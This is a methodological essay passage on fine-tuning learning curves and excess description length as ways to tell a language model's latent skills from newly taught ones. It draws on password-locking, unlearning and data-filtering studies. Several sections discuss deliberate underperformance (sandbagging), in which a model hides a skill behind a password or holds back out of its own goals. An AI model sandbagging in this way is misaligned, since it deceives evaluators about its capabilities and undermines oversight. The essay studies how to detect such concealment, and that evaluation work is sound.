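The network relearned faster when it had more practice at counting *b* in pretraining. With plenty of practice, it was counting *a* well again after 100 to 1,000 training steps. When *b* had made up only 0.1% of the counting examples, relearning took about 3,000 steps. The comparison network took 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and did so only with the higher of two learning rates.

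So the returning skill had a large advantage in the first case and a modest one in the second, where the new learner took only one and a half times as long. The new learner could already count a different letter, so it is a fair stand-in for a model with related knowledge, the case an evaluator is most likely to mistake for a latent skill.

Jain and colleagues describe the return of the skill as sample-efficient, but they measured it in training steps. They fine-tuned with batches of 96, so 100 steps amount to 9,600 examples, counting any repeats, far more than the one to four demonstrations that unlocked the password-locked models. The networks were tiny and the learning rates deliberately low, so the absolute numbers mean little for a large language model, but the order in which the networks learned does carry over.

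They repeated the experiment with models of 91 million parameters that write children's stories on request. A request could ask for a plot twist. Jain and colleagues used three ways of training the models to stop writing twists:

- **Filtering** continued training on stories without twists.
- **Randomisation** did the same, but also labelled some of those stories as having a twist, so that the models learned to ignore the request.
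- **Mix and match** replaced requests for another feature, foreshadowing, with requests for a twist.

They then trained all the models on stories with twists, along with a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. The table shows how many of the stories a separate classifier judged to contain a twist. For the first three rows, the removal used the higher of two learning rates.

| Steps of training on twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
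|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Removed by randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Removed by mix and match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never learned | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The most useful comparison is between the second and fourth rows, because both models start at 12%. After 30 steps, the model that had once written twists is at 56% and the other is at 31%. The gap is still 25 points after 300 steps, but by 3,000 steps the other model has caught up.

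The individual percentages are noisy, as the fall from 88% to 50% in the third row suggests. Nearly all are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may be based on very few stories. The loss on stories with twists is stronger evidence for the same conclusion. Within 30 to 300 steps, the models that had previously learned about twists reached a loss that the model new to them never matched.

According to Jain and colleagues, the skill returns quickly because fine-tuning added what they call a wrapper, a small change on top of the old skill that leaves most of it intact. In some of the counting networks, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the original ability. Even a network deliberately trained to give wrong counts was faster to retrain than the comparison networks.

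Fine-tuning can also destroy a skill. Another set of experiments used networks with parameters computed directly from a known counting program. After fine-tuning at a very high learning rate, the program's skill did not come back under the gentler training that revived it in other cases. Reverse fine-tuning thus gave different results for a skill hidden under a thin wrapper and a skill that had been destroyed, even though neither network could count correctly at the start.

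### Facts that a model does and doesn't know

Factual questions offer a more natural test, because pretraining teaches every model some facts and not others. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions about people, places and works by how well Google's PaLM 2-S model could answer them. They put each question to the model in ten different prompts, and for each prompt they collected the model's top answer and 16 more drawn with some randomness.

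A fact counted as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. The rest fell into three groups. The model's top choice was always right for highly known facts, sometimes right for "maybe known" facts, and never right for weakly known facts, though some of the random answers for weakly known facts were right.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers. When half of a set was known and half unknown, the model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked within five to ten epochs, when it had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had memorised them all.

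This supports the idea that new facts take more training than old ones, though speed here is measured in passes over a fixed set rather than in distinct examples. The held-out results are better evidence of what the examples taught. The next table shows accuracy on each kind of test question when training stopped at the peak.

| Training examples | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
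|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 59.2% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% |

The best result for unknown facts was only 3.2%, after 50 epochs of training on other unknown facts. This is good evidence that the sorting worked and the model didn't know these facts.

The coverage model of teaching predicts a climb because the test questions cover pieces that have appeared in training. Here the training and test questions had no people, places or other entities in common, so the missing pieces never appeared. A curve for unknown facts would therefore stay flat however many examples the evaluator added. A test that mixes known and unknown facts could then produce an early jump and a plateau at the share of facts already known. The jump would correctly indicate latent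 knowledge, but only of that share.

In the bottom row, the model was trained only on answers that were new to it, yet it still scored 95.6% on highly known facts. The examples could show it what kind of answer to give but couldn't supply the test answers, so it needed little teaching to answer questions about facts it already knew.

A few examples don't bring out everything a model partly learned in pretraining. The model could sometimes answer questions about weakly known facts correctly, so by Gekhman and colleagues' definition it had some association with those facts. Yet after thousands of examples it answered at most 12.1% of these questions correctly in the table, and longer training on weakly known examples raised this only to 17.2%.

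Continued training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on highly known ones, from 95.6% to 55.8% after 50 epochs. An evaluator who trains for too long trying to teach a skill may therefore lower the score on parts of the test that the model could have passed. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, so the size of these effects could differ in other models.

### Relearning what a model never read

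Researchers have compared two methods meant to produce a model without dangerous knowledge. One is to filter the subject out of the pretraining data, and the other is unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge after pretraining. If unlearning only hides the knowledge, fine-tuning should restore it much faster than it can teach it to a filtered model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a difference of this kind. They removed documents about hazardous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on text about that subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining, whose protections attackers can often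 undo within a few hundred steps.

These figures describe training on running text, so they can't be read as numbers of demonstrations. The filtered models may also have learned some of what the filtering was meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data. We can be more confident that a skill was absent from a filtered model than from an unlearned one, but nobody can check every sentence in the filtered model's training data.

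*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) treats the filtered model as the standard that unlearning should meet. After an attempt to suppress a model's Korean or arithmetic, the method trains a new network, starting from random parameters, to imitate that model. The new network copies the suppressed behaviour without inheriting the old parameters, where the skill might remain. The paper then compares how the suppressed model, its imitator and a filtered model relearn the skill. Copying makes the unlearning more robust, as the title indicates.

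*DETER* (2026) suggests that a model can be slower to learn a subject than one that never met it. Adding active suppression to filtering, so that training works against learning the subject throughout pretraining, made the knowledge substantially harder to acquire later than filtering alone did. A very slow curve can therefore mean that the model was trained against learning the subject, so the length of the delay is not a simple measure of how much the model knew.

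This work and the password experiments provide only some of the likelihoods an evaluator needs. There is good evidence that a skill hidden behind a password usually surfaces early. It is much less clear how often a large model would show the same early jump for a skill it lacks, because the experiments on models without the skill measured training in steps, tokens or passes over the data, not in distinct examples.

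### How deep does an artificial lock go?

The password experiments may underestimate how many examples it takes to unlock a skill that is hidden for natural reasons. The experimenters locked each skill by fine-tuning a capable model, and Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often leaves only a thin wrapper over an existing skill, which a little more fine-tuning could plausibly remove.

One odd result supports this worry. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on a few of the weak model's own answers, which should have taught them nothing. Scores rose slightly on two of four tasks. The effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations, so it can't explain the main results, but it suggests that almost any training could disturb some of the locks.

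A password is also an unusual reason for a skill to stay hidden. In a more natural variant, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to solve maths problems well in English and badly in Spanish, with formulas also typed differently in the two languages. The model saw no good answers in the Spanish format during locking. A few correct Spanish examples were still enough to unlock the skill, so the quick recovery doesn't depend on a password.

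The most direct answer comes from models that were never unlocked. Greenblatt and colleagues used the toy task for this because training large models from scratch would have cost too much. The task has 32 simple functions that each turn four digits into four others. Each prompt contains the names of two functions and four digits, and the network has to apply the functions in turn. The strong version does this correctly, while the weak version treats 16 of the functions as if they left the digits unchanged.

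They then trained two kinds of network, each with 18 million parameters. One kind learned all the functions first and was locked afterwards, like the larger models. The other learned from the locked data from the start, so it had no earlier, unlocked state for fine-tuning to restore. The networks locked from the start needed two to four times as much data as the others to unlock to the same extent. Among the networks locked afterwards, those trained on more locking data were also harder to unlock.

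Needing two to four times as many examples moves a curve one or two doublings to the right on a logarithmic axis. To use invented figures, if a lock added by fine-tuning opened after 4 examples, the deeper one would open after 8 to 16, and an evaluator would still call that an early jump. The networks locked from scratch all unlocked after a small number of demonstrations, which is good evidence against the claim that fast unlocking happens only because locks are added late.

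It answers the rest of the objection less well. Both kinds of network learned the same simple rule, to do one thing if the password is there and another if it isn't. Both also practised the good answers throughout, so the hidden skill stayed strong. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that hidden skills may be less salient in realistic models, and they consider their results more informative about deliberate underperformance than about ordinary failures to bring out a skill.

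The results may be optimistic even for deliberate underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which also elicited hidden skills by training, warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of goals they have developed or their reasoning about the situation. Such a model could still have a reason to perform badly after training on a few worked answers.

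So there is strong reason to expect an early jump when a model has been trained well on a skill and shows it only when a simple condition is met. A skill that pretraining left half-formed is probably closer to the weakly known facts in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, where thousands of examples brought out only a small share of those facts.

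## How should the curves be measured, fitted and compared?

To compare a model that has a skill with one that lacks it, an evaluator must measure both models' learning curves by the same procedure, with enough repeats to tell a difference from noise.

### Running the experiment

The evaluator needs separate sets of problems for training, for choosing the training settings (the validation set), and for the final score (the test set). After removing duplicates, the evaluator shuffles the training pool and takes the first example as the smallest training set, the first two as the next, then the first four, and so on up to 4,096. These training sets are nested, meaning that each contains all the smaller ones. When the evaluator compares scores at 16 and 32 examples, the two training sets therefore differ only in the 16 examples that the larger one adds.

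The curve should begin at a single example. One demonstration was often enough to unlock the models that Greenblatt and colleagues built, so a curve that began at 100 examples would have shown only the plateau. The small sets also take little computation. The 12 sets from 1 to 2,048 examples contain 4,095 examples in all, so one pass over all of them takes about as much computation as one pass over the largest set.

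When a training set has only four examples, the result can depend heavily on which four they are. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines the learning curve as an average over many possible training sets of each size, because any one set can give an unusual result. An evaluator might shuffle the pool five times and build a nested series of training sets from each shuffle. Training itself is partly random, so each set should have at least two runs with different random seeds. Thirteen sizes, five shuffles and two seeds make 130 runs, each starting from a fresh copy of the original model.

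The best training settings change with the number of examples. Viering and Loog warn that tuning the settings once and then fixing them produces curves that are worse than the learner could achieve. For example, with ten epochs and batches of up to four examples, a run on four examples takes 10 steps, while a run on 4,096 takes 10,240. Ten steps may be too few to change the model's behaviour, so a latent skill could look absent at the start of the curve. At each size, the evaluator should therefore try several learning rates and lengths of training, save the model at intervals, and keep the version with the best validation score, even if it isn't the last one (early stopping).

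Validation answers also supply information. If a run trains on four examples and the evaluator uses 200 validation problems to choose among 64 saved versions, the experiment has used 204 worked answers. But the choice can convey at most log₂ 64, or 6 bits, which might help bring out an existing skill but is far too little to teach one with thousands of separate pieces. An evaluator estimating how few worked answers an outsider would need should still count the validation problems.

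Training loss is no substitute for the test score. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss fell abruptly whenever the model began another pass over the questions, from about 0.8 to 0.5 after the first pass and to under 0.2 after the second. They first suspected a bug, because neural networks usually need many passes to memorise their training examples.

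To test whether the model was memorising questions after seeing them once, they raised and lowered the learning rate within each epoch and kept the questions in the same order. In the second epoch, the training loss fell sharply on questions the model had first seen at a high learning rate, then rose again on those it had first seen at a low one. Memorisation explains this pattern well, because the model would have stored more of each question when it was taking larger steps. On a graph of training loss alone, the drop would have looked like sudden learning.

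The loss on held-out questions can mislead in the opposite direction. In another of their runs, this loss rose in the last epoch while accuracy on the same questions kept improving. The loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the model had become overconfident. Stopping training when the held-out loss begins to rise may therefore mean stopping before accuracy has peaked, so the stopping rule should use the same measure as the final curve.

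### Two invented models

Suppose an evaluator follows this procedure with two models, A and B, and tests each on 500 held-out questions. The scores in this example are invented.

| Distinct examples | 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 61% | 74% | 77% | 78% | 78% | 79% |
| Model B | 20% | 25% | 33% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 63% |

Two numbers describe most of the difference. One is the gap recovered with 16 examples, with the last measured score standing in for the ceiling:

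$$\text{A: } \frac{74-20}{79-20} = 92\% \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{33-20}{63-20} = 30\%$$

The other measure is the late slope, the number of points gained per doubling of the training examples once the early rise is over. There are six doublings between 64 and 4,096 examples, so A's late slope is (79 − 77)/6, or about 0.3 points, and B's is (63 − 40)/6, or about 3.8 points.

The last measured score is a reasonable estimate of A's ceiling but not of B's, because B is still improving. If the true ceiling were 80% for both models, A's figure would barely change, to 90%, but B's would drop to 22%.

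A score on 500 questions also has sampling error, because another 500 questions would give a slightly different score. If a model would answer a proportion p of all such questions correctly, the standard error with N questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error is about 1.9 points for a score of 78% and 2.2 points for a score of 40%. A measured score would fall within two standard errors, or roughly four points, of its true value about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

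A's gain of two points between 64 and 4,096 examples amounts to ten questions. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be 2.6 points. Because both models are tested on the same questions, the evaluator can instead count the questions that only one of them gets right. Suppose the model trained on 4,096 examples gets 30 questions right that the other missed, and misses 20 that the other got right. The standard error is then 1.4 points, which is still too large to reliably distinguish a two-point gain from chance.

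The late slopes are easier to tell apart. Even if we treat the last four scores on each curve as independent, the standard error of the slope is about 0.4 points per doubling for A and 0.5 for B. A's slope is consistent with no further learning, while B's is more than seven standard errors above zero.

The choice of training examples adds a separate error. If A's five series scored 68%, 71%, 74%, 77% and 80% with 16 examples, the average would be 74% with a standard error of 2.1 points. More shuffles would reduce this error but not the error from the choice of test questions, because every run uses the same questions.

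On a linear axis, B's curve would also look like a jump and a plateau, because 65% of its gain (28 of 43 points) comes in the first 6% of the data. Viering and Loog recommend considering logarithmic axes, partly because a linear axis can hide small but real gains. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so the starting score must be marked separately at the left.

### Formulas for the curve

Fitting a formula uses all the scores at once and lets evaluators predict scores at dataset sizes nobody has tried. Four simple formulas cover most of the shapes evaluators look for. In each, n is the number of distinct examples.

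| Curve | Score | Meaning of the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Saturating exponential | $c-(c-s)\,e^{-n/\tau}$ | s is the starting score, c the ceiling, and τ the number of examples that closes 63% of the gap |
| Power law with a ceiling | $c-a\,n^{-b}$ | c is the ceiling, a the distance below it after one example, and b the speed at which that distance shrinks |
| Log-linear | $a+m\log_2 n$ | a is the score after one example and m the points gained per doubling |
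| Logistic in log n | $s+\dfrac{c-s}{1+(n_{50}/n)^{h}}$ | s is the starting score, c the ceiling, n₅₀ the number of examples that closes half the gap, and h the steepness of the rise |

A saturating exponential goes from 10% to 90% of its gain within a 22-fold increase in examples, or about four and a half doublings, so on a logarithmic axis it looks like a jump whatever the value of τ. In the coverage model of teaching, a skill with 500 equally common pieces follows exactly this formula with τ = 500. A good exponential fit is therefore evidence of a latent skill only if τ is also small. The formula rises too abruptly to fit model A. If we set the ceiling at 78% and make the curve pass through A's scores at 0 and 4 examples, it reaches 77.6% at 16 examples, where A scored 74%.

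With a power law, each doubling of n removes a fraction 1 − 2^(−b) of the remaining distance, or about 10% if b is 0.15. The power law breaks down at zero examples, so some researchers add another constant to n.

The log-linear formula has no ceiling, so a line through B's scores would pass 100% at about 3.4 million examples. Viering and Loog consider logarithmic fits suspect because any score with an upper limit must eventually fall below the line. The line may still describe the data well over the range that an evaluator can practically test.

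A logistic curve can be sudden or gradual, depending on h. With h = 1, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes an 81-fold increase in examples, or 6.3 doublings. With h = 0.5, it takes 12.7 doublings, and the middle of the curve is almost straight on a logarithmic axis. An evaluator who sees only the middle can't distinguish it from a log-linear gain.

There is no general reason to prefer one of these formulas. Viering and Loog found that power laws with a constant limit often fit well, but they describe a study of 121 datasets in which an exponential gave the best fit on 64 and a power law on 13. They recommend trying several formulas and reporting the best one's parameters and how well it fits.

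Lin, Huang and colleagues developed a formula specifically for fine-tuning in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024). They fine-tuned 30 models, with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters, on translation, summarisation and a mixture of instruction-following tasks. They doubled the training set repeatedly from 200 to 1,638,400 examples, ran each size three times, and searched for the best learning rate and batch size. On graphs with logarithmic axes, the loss fell slowly at first as the training set grew, then more steeply, until it settled into a nearly straight line.

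The usual power law can't produce that slow start, because on such a graph its slope only gets shallower as the data grow. Lin and colleagues' rectified law adds one term:

$$L(D) = \frac{G}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the held-out loss after training on D examples, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The exponent β describes how quickly more examples reduce the loss, and G scales the part of the loss that training can remove. The new term, D_l, is the pre-learned data size, which represents what the model already learned about the task in pretraining. The typical error of the fit was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older formula, which also has four adjustable parameters.

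Suppose β is 0.5. With D_l = 100, the first 100 examples remove only 9% of the removable loss. Removing half takes 10,000 examples, compared with 100 when D_l = 10. So a larger amount of pre-learned data gives a flatter start, which seems to contradict the usual reading that prior knowledge produces an early jump.

The formula treats prior knowledge as examples that have already lowered the model's loss, so a few more make little difference. A latent skill is knowledge that the model isn't yet using, which D_l can't represent. These experiments also wouldn't have shown an early jump, because their smallest training set had 200 examples.

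The rectified law can be rewritten as a logistic curve in log D, with the loss halfway between its starting value and its limit at D_l^(1/β) examples. An evaluator can therefore fit the same kind of curve to losses and scores. The two curves may still have quite different shapes for the same model, because the loss can fall steadily for some time before the final answers become correct.

### Testing a fit on sizes it has not seen

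A flexible formula can fit a few points closely and still predict the next one badly. Viering and Loog advise splitting the points on a learning curve into training and test sets. For models A and B, the evaluator can fit each formula to the scores up to 256 examples and then use it to predict the last two. The logistic fits below hold the starting score at 20%.

| | 1,024 examples | 4,096 examples |
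|---|---|---|
| Model A, measured | 78% | 79% |
| Log-linear prediction | 86% | 91% |
| Logistic prediction | 78% | 78% |
| Model B, measured | 55% | 63% |
| Log-linear prediction | 56% | 63% |
| Logistic prediction, ceiling 56% | 52% | 54% |
| Logistic prediction, ceiling 70% | 56% | 62% |

For A, the line overshoots by 8 and then 12 points, while the logistic curve is within one point both times. On the logistic curve, A reaches half its gain after about two examples.

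B has two logistic rows because the scores up to 256 examples hardly constrain its ceiling. Ceilings of 56% and 70% both fit those four scores to within two points, which is no more than the sampling error, but their predictions for 4,096 examples differ by eight points. The score measured there is closer to the prediction from the higher ceiling, but it isn't enough to distinguish that curve from the straight line. The evaluator can say that B was still improving with each doubling, but not at what score it would level off.

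Lin and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to predict results on a full dataset from small subsets. Fitting their whole formula was sensitive to the few points available, so they found the straight part of the curve and extended that instead.

The bootstrap shows roughly how much such conclusions depend on luck by imitating repeats of the experiment with the existing results. In each round, the evaluator draws five times from the five nested series with replacement, so that some series repeat and others are left out, and draws 500 questions the same way. The evaluator then recalculates the scores, refits the formulas, and records the late slope and the predictions. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the slopes gives an approximate range for the true slope. The choice between formulas is more secure if the same one best predicts the scores at the larger sizes in most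 rounds.

The draw has to be of whole series, because the points within a series share examples and tend to be too high or too low together. Five series allow only 126 different combinations, so the range will be rough and probably too narrow. But it doesn't depend on errors being bell-shaped with no upper or lower limit, as the error estimates from fitting software usually do. Viering and Loog question that assumption for learning curves, since a loss can't be negative.

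To judge whether a curve's shape is unusual for the task, an evaluator would ideally repeat the procedure with a reference model that has similar general ability but lacks the skill, perhaps because its developers filtered the subject out of its pretraining data. If B were such a model, it would need about 2,900 examples to reach the 61% that A reached with four. Comparing how many examples each model needs to reach the same score is more informative than comparing scores at one training-set size, because the scores may converge as examples are added, as they did in Jain and colleagues' story-writing experiment. An early jump in both models would suggest that the task is quick to learn, or that the gain is mostly format learning (learning how to present an answer).

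### Averages that hide a jump

Averaging over several series of examples reduces noise, but it can also change the shape of the curve. Suppose five series each jump from 20% to 80%, at 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 examples respectively. The average scores at those sizes are 32%, 44%, 56%, 68% and 80%. This is a log-linear gain of exactly 12 points per doubling, although no single run scored between 20% and 80%.

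Psychologists have known about this problem since at least the 1930s. As *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* explains, people may each discover the rule for sorting objects all at once but at different times, so the average at any moment mixes those who have the rule with those who don't. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam re-examined the records of individual animals in conditioning experiments and found that behaviour often changed abruptly where the group average rose gradually.

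The averaging problem affects people's practice curves too. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes four tasks in which the group's improvement closely followed a smooth power law. But a smooth function best described the curves of only 14% to 22% of the participants in each task, and the rest improved in steps.

Even when every individual improves smoothly, the average may follow a different formula. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that individual practice curves were exponential and that the famous power law came from averaging them. The mathematics is simple in one case. Suppose each learner's remaining error after n examples is e^(−rn), and the rates r vary between learners with density Te^(−Tr), where T is a constant. The average error is

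$$\int_0^\infty T e^{-Tr}\, e^{-rn}\, dr = \frac{T}{T+n}$$

The average curve falls as a power law once n is much larger than T, even though no individual learner's curve does. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) accepts that the power law was an artefact of averaging and finds that an exponential with an initial delay fits better in most of the settings it examines.

In language-model experiments, each nested series corresponds to an individual learner, so an evaluator should plot every series as a thin line behind the average and report the spread at each training-set size. If the scores at 16 examples fall into two clusters, one near the start and one near the ceiling, the average describes neither well. Viering and Loog also suggest plotting the median or other percentiles.

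Lining the curves up at the size where each one jumps, instead of at zero, makes a shared sudden change easier to see. But every noisy curve has a largest step, and lining curves up at that step would make even pure noise look like a jump. Using half the test questions to find the step and the other half to measure it avoids this.

The formulas can be fitted to each thin line as well as to the average. If each line fits a steep logistic curve with a different halfway point, the log-linear average mainly reflects how much the halfway points vary. They could vary because some examples are much more diagnostic than others, or because training sometimes fails with small sets. Rerunning the same sets with other random seeds would help to distinguish these explanations, because a good set of examples should work with most seeds.

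### Curves that go down

In all four formulas in the table, performance never gets worse with more examples, at least with the parameters an evaluator would expect. In real curves, it sometimes does. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) notes that most AI researchers seem to expect performance to improve with more data, and that many may be surprised that it can get worse.

Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured how often this happens with more than 20 learning methods on a large collection of classification datasets, repeating each measurement with 25 different splits of the data. On a curated set of 72 datasets, about 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that the error either increased somewhere or failed to show diminishing returns. The rate was 1.5% for decision trees and about 28% for small neural networks, though rescaling the input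 data largely fixed the problem for the networks.

The ill-behaved curves took several forms. In peaking, the error rises and then falls again. In dipping, it rises and doesn't recover within the range tested. In a phase transition, it drops suddenly after a long period of little progress. An evaluator might attribute this kind of abrupt improvement to a latent skill.

These were tables of data, not text, and most of the methods have little in common with a language model, so the 14% figure can't be used to estimate how often fine-tuning curves are ill-behaved. But some of the causes could carry over. Yan and colleagues traced several peaks in the neural networks' curves to the way the batch size interacted with the size of the training set. This might affect fine-tuning through leftover batches. With batches of 16 and a training set of 17, the last batch in each epoch contains a single example,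 which can move the parameters as far as a full batch does. Using powers of two for both sizes avoids such leftovers.

Dipping can also happen because training optimises something other than the score on the curve. According to Viering and Loog, it can occur only when the two differ. Fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the worked answers more probable, whereas the test usually counts correct final answers. A larger set of badly worded demonstrations could therefore reduce both the loss and the score.

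An apparent drop may also be noise. To test whether a drop was real, Yan and colleagues compared every pair of sizes on a curve, using the same splits of the data for both, and tightened the significance threshold to account for the number of pairs. The 13 sizes from 1 to 4,096 make 78 pairs, so a 5% threshold becomes 0.05/78, or about 0.06%. Without that correction, an evaluator who searches a curve for its worst drop will often find one that looks significant only by chance.

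A curve measured at too few training-set sizes can miss real irregularities. An earlier version of the same database had a quarter as many sizes as the newer one, and about 8% of its curves were significantly ill-behaved. The newer version has eight sizes per doubling, while the procedure described here has one. An evaluator can use the doubling sizes to find where the curve bends or drops, then add sizes in between. The extra sizes are worth adding before fitting anything, because Yan and colleagues found that the typical squared error of a fitted power law was more than ten times as large on curves that did not consistently improve.

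### Area under the curve

A single number would make it easier to compare many tasks. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define a task's data efficiency as the area under its learning curve after both axes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled vertical axis shows the fraction of the gap to an estimated ceiling that the model has recovered. An area near 1 means the model gets close to the ceiling with few examples.

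They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, with training sets of 50 to 5,000 examples. On some tasks accuracy rose with just 50 examples, while on others it barely moved until the training set reached some larger size, and then improved a great deal. The starting score was a poor predictor of which would happen, which agrees with Donoway and colleagues' point about latent and absent skills.

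The area depends on several choices, including the scale of the axis. Suppose the ceiling is 80% for both models A and B, and we join their scores with straight lines. On a logarithmic axis from 4 to 4,096 examples, A has an area of 0.92 and B has 0.40. On a linear axis from 0 to 4,096, A has 0.97 and B has 0.61, because the linear axis gives three-quarters of the weight to sizes above 1,024. Je and Raffel used a logarithmic axis because most of the change happened with small training sets.

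The estimate of the ceiling matters just as much. If we use B's own best score of 63% as the ceiling instead of 80%, its area on the logarithmic axis rises from 0.40 to 0.56. Je and Raffel used the higher of human performance and the model's best observed score. They acknowledge that a given model may never reach human performance. On two broad question sets, MMLU and MedMCQA, the model remained below about 75% of the human level even with 10,000 examples. A model that learned all it was going to learn almost immediately, but plateaued well below the human level, would then have a small area.

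Very different curves can also have the same area. If a model closes half the gap with its first example and never improves again, the area under its curve is 0.5. The area is the same if the model climbs in a straight line from the bottom of the gap to the top. Evaluators would interpret these two curves in opposite ways, so the area can't replace the curve for this purpose. Viering and Loog also object that the area treats all training-set sizes as equally likely and can't distinguish curves that cross.

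Je and Raffel wanted to help people decide how many examples to collect. When a larger training set gave a worse score, they therefore replaced that score with the best one from a smaller set, since anyone could choose to train on less data. An evaluator who studies the curve's shape shouldn't do this, because one lucky score at 50 examples would replace every lower score after it and look like a plateau.

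To predict the area without training at every size, they took 32 examples on which the model had low confidence and measured how closely the gradients of each pair agreed. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. Tasks with closer agreement tended to have larger areas, with a rank correlation of 0.675, and the predictions missed the true area by 0.086 on average. They had to refit the formula for turning agreement into area for each family of models.

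This agreement may help explain why some curves rise early. A few examples can have much the same effect as many if they all push the model in the same direction, as in the selection argument, whereas training is closer to the coverage model if each example pushes in its own direction. Average agreement fell from 0.21 before fine-tuning to 0.11 after 50 examples, and then only to about 0.10 after 500. The first 50 examples therefore seem to supply most of what the examples have in common, but that common part could be an existing skill, the answer format or a simple rule that was new to the model.

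## Does counting bits of information separate the two better than counting examples?

A learning curve counts all training examples equally, although some contain far more that is new to the model than others. A worked solution may be full of steps the model would never have written, or it may be almost what the model would have produced anyway. Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length (EDL) in January 2026. It replaces the count of examples with an estimate, in bits, of how much generalizable information the model absorbed from them.

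### How to calculate EDL

The calculation starts with the loss on each example, which is −log₂ p bits when the model gives the correct answer probability p. The loss is 3 bits if p is 1/8 and 1 bit if p is 1/2.

A loss in bits is also the length of a message. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers. She sends the answers one at a time, in a code that uses shorter messages for answers that are more probable under the model. After each answer, both people train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical and the next message is usually shorter. The total length of the messages is the sum of the losses on each example just before the model trained on it.

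Some of those bits have nothing to do with learning. If several wordings of an answer are equally good, even a perfectly trained model can't predict which one comes next. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what it would cost to send the same number of new answers with the trained model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \; - \; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of distinct examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. The sum covers only the first pass through the data, even if the final model trained for many more, because repeating an example requires no new message.

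In an invented case with four examples, a model learning a latent skill has losses of 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and its final test loss is 0.4 bits. The losses add up to 5.0 bits, and subtracting 4 × 0.4 leaves an EDL of 3.4 bits. On a new skill that the model has barely started to learn, the losses are 3.0, 2.9, 2.9 and 2.8 bits, and the final test loss is 2.8 bits. These losses add up to 11.6 bits, but subtracting 4 × 2.8 leaves an EDL of only 0.4 bits.

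So the new skill has the smaller EDL, but on its own a small EDL can mean either that the model had little to learn or that it has learned little so far. An evaluator can tell which from the test loss, which fell from 3.0 to 0.4 bits for the latent skill but only to 2.8 for the new one.

EDL grew out of two earlier measures. In 2020, Voita and Titov used description lengths to study probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal numbers. If the labels compress well, the information is easy to extract. In 2021, Whitney and colleagues proposed surplus description length, which has the same first term as EDL but subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach.

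If that lowest loss were 0.4 bits in both invented cases, surplus description length would be 3.4 bits for the latent skill and 10 bits for the new one, because it includes the errors the model still makes. This looks like the more sensible ranking, but an evaluator rarely knows the lowest possible loss. EDL uses the final test loss, which is always available, so it is practical for small datasets, but it gives a low bit count when learning is unfinished.

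### A rise or a fall in bits per example

Donoway and colleagues predict that plotting EDL per example against the number of examples will give different curves for elicitation and teaching. If a skill is latent, the first few examples supply nearly all the information, so the average falls throughout. The average should rise before it falls if the skill is new.

The second prediction comes from the coverage model with K equally common pieces, where the share still missing after n examples is about e^(−n/K). Suppose an answer costs Δ extra bits until its piece has appeared in training. Adding up the losses and subtracting the final test loss gives

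$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

When n is small, this is close to Δn²/(2K), so doubling the examples quadruples the EDL and doubles the EDL per example. At this stage the trained model still lacks most of the pieces, so its test loss is nearly as high as its starting loss, and the subtraction cancels almost the whole sum. Once the model has seen every piece, the total EDL stays at KΔ and the EDL per example falls. The EDL per example peaks at about 1.79K examples, when the model has seen about 83% of the pieces.

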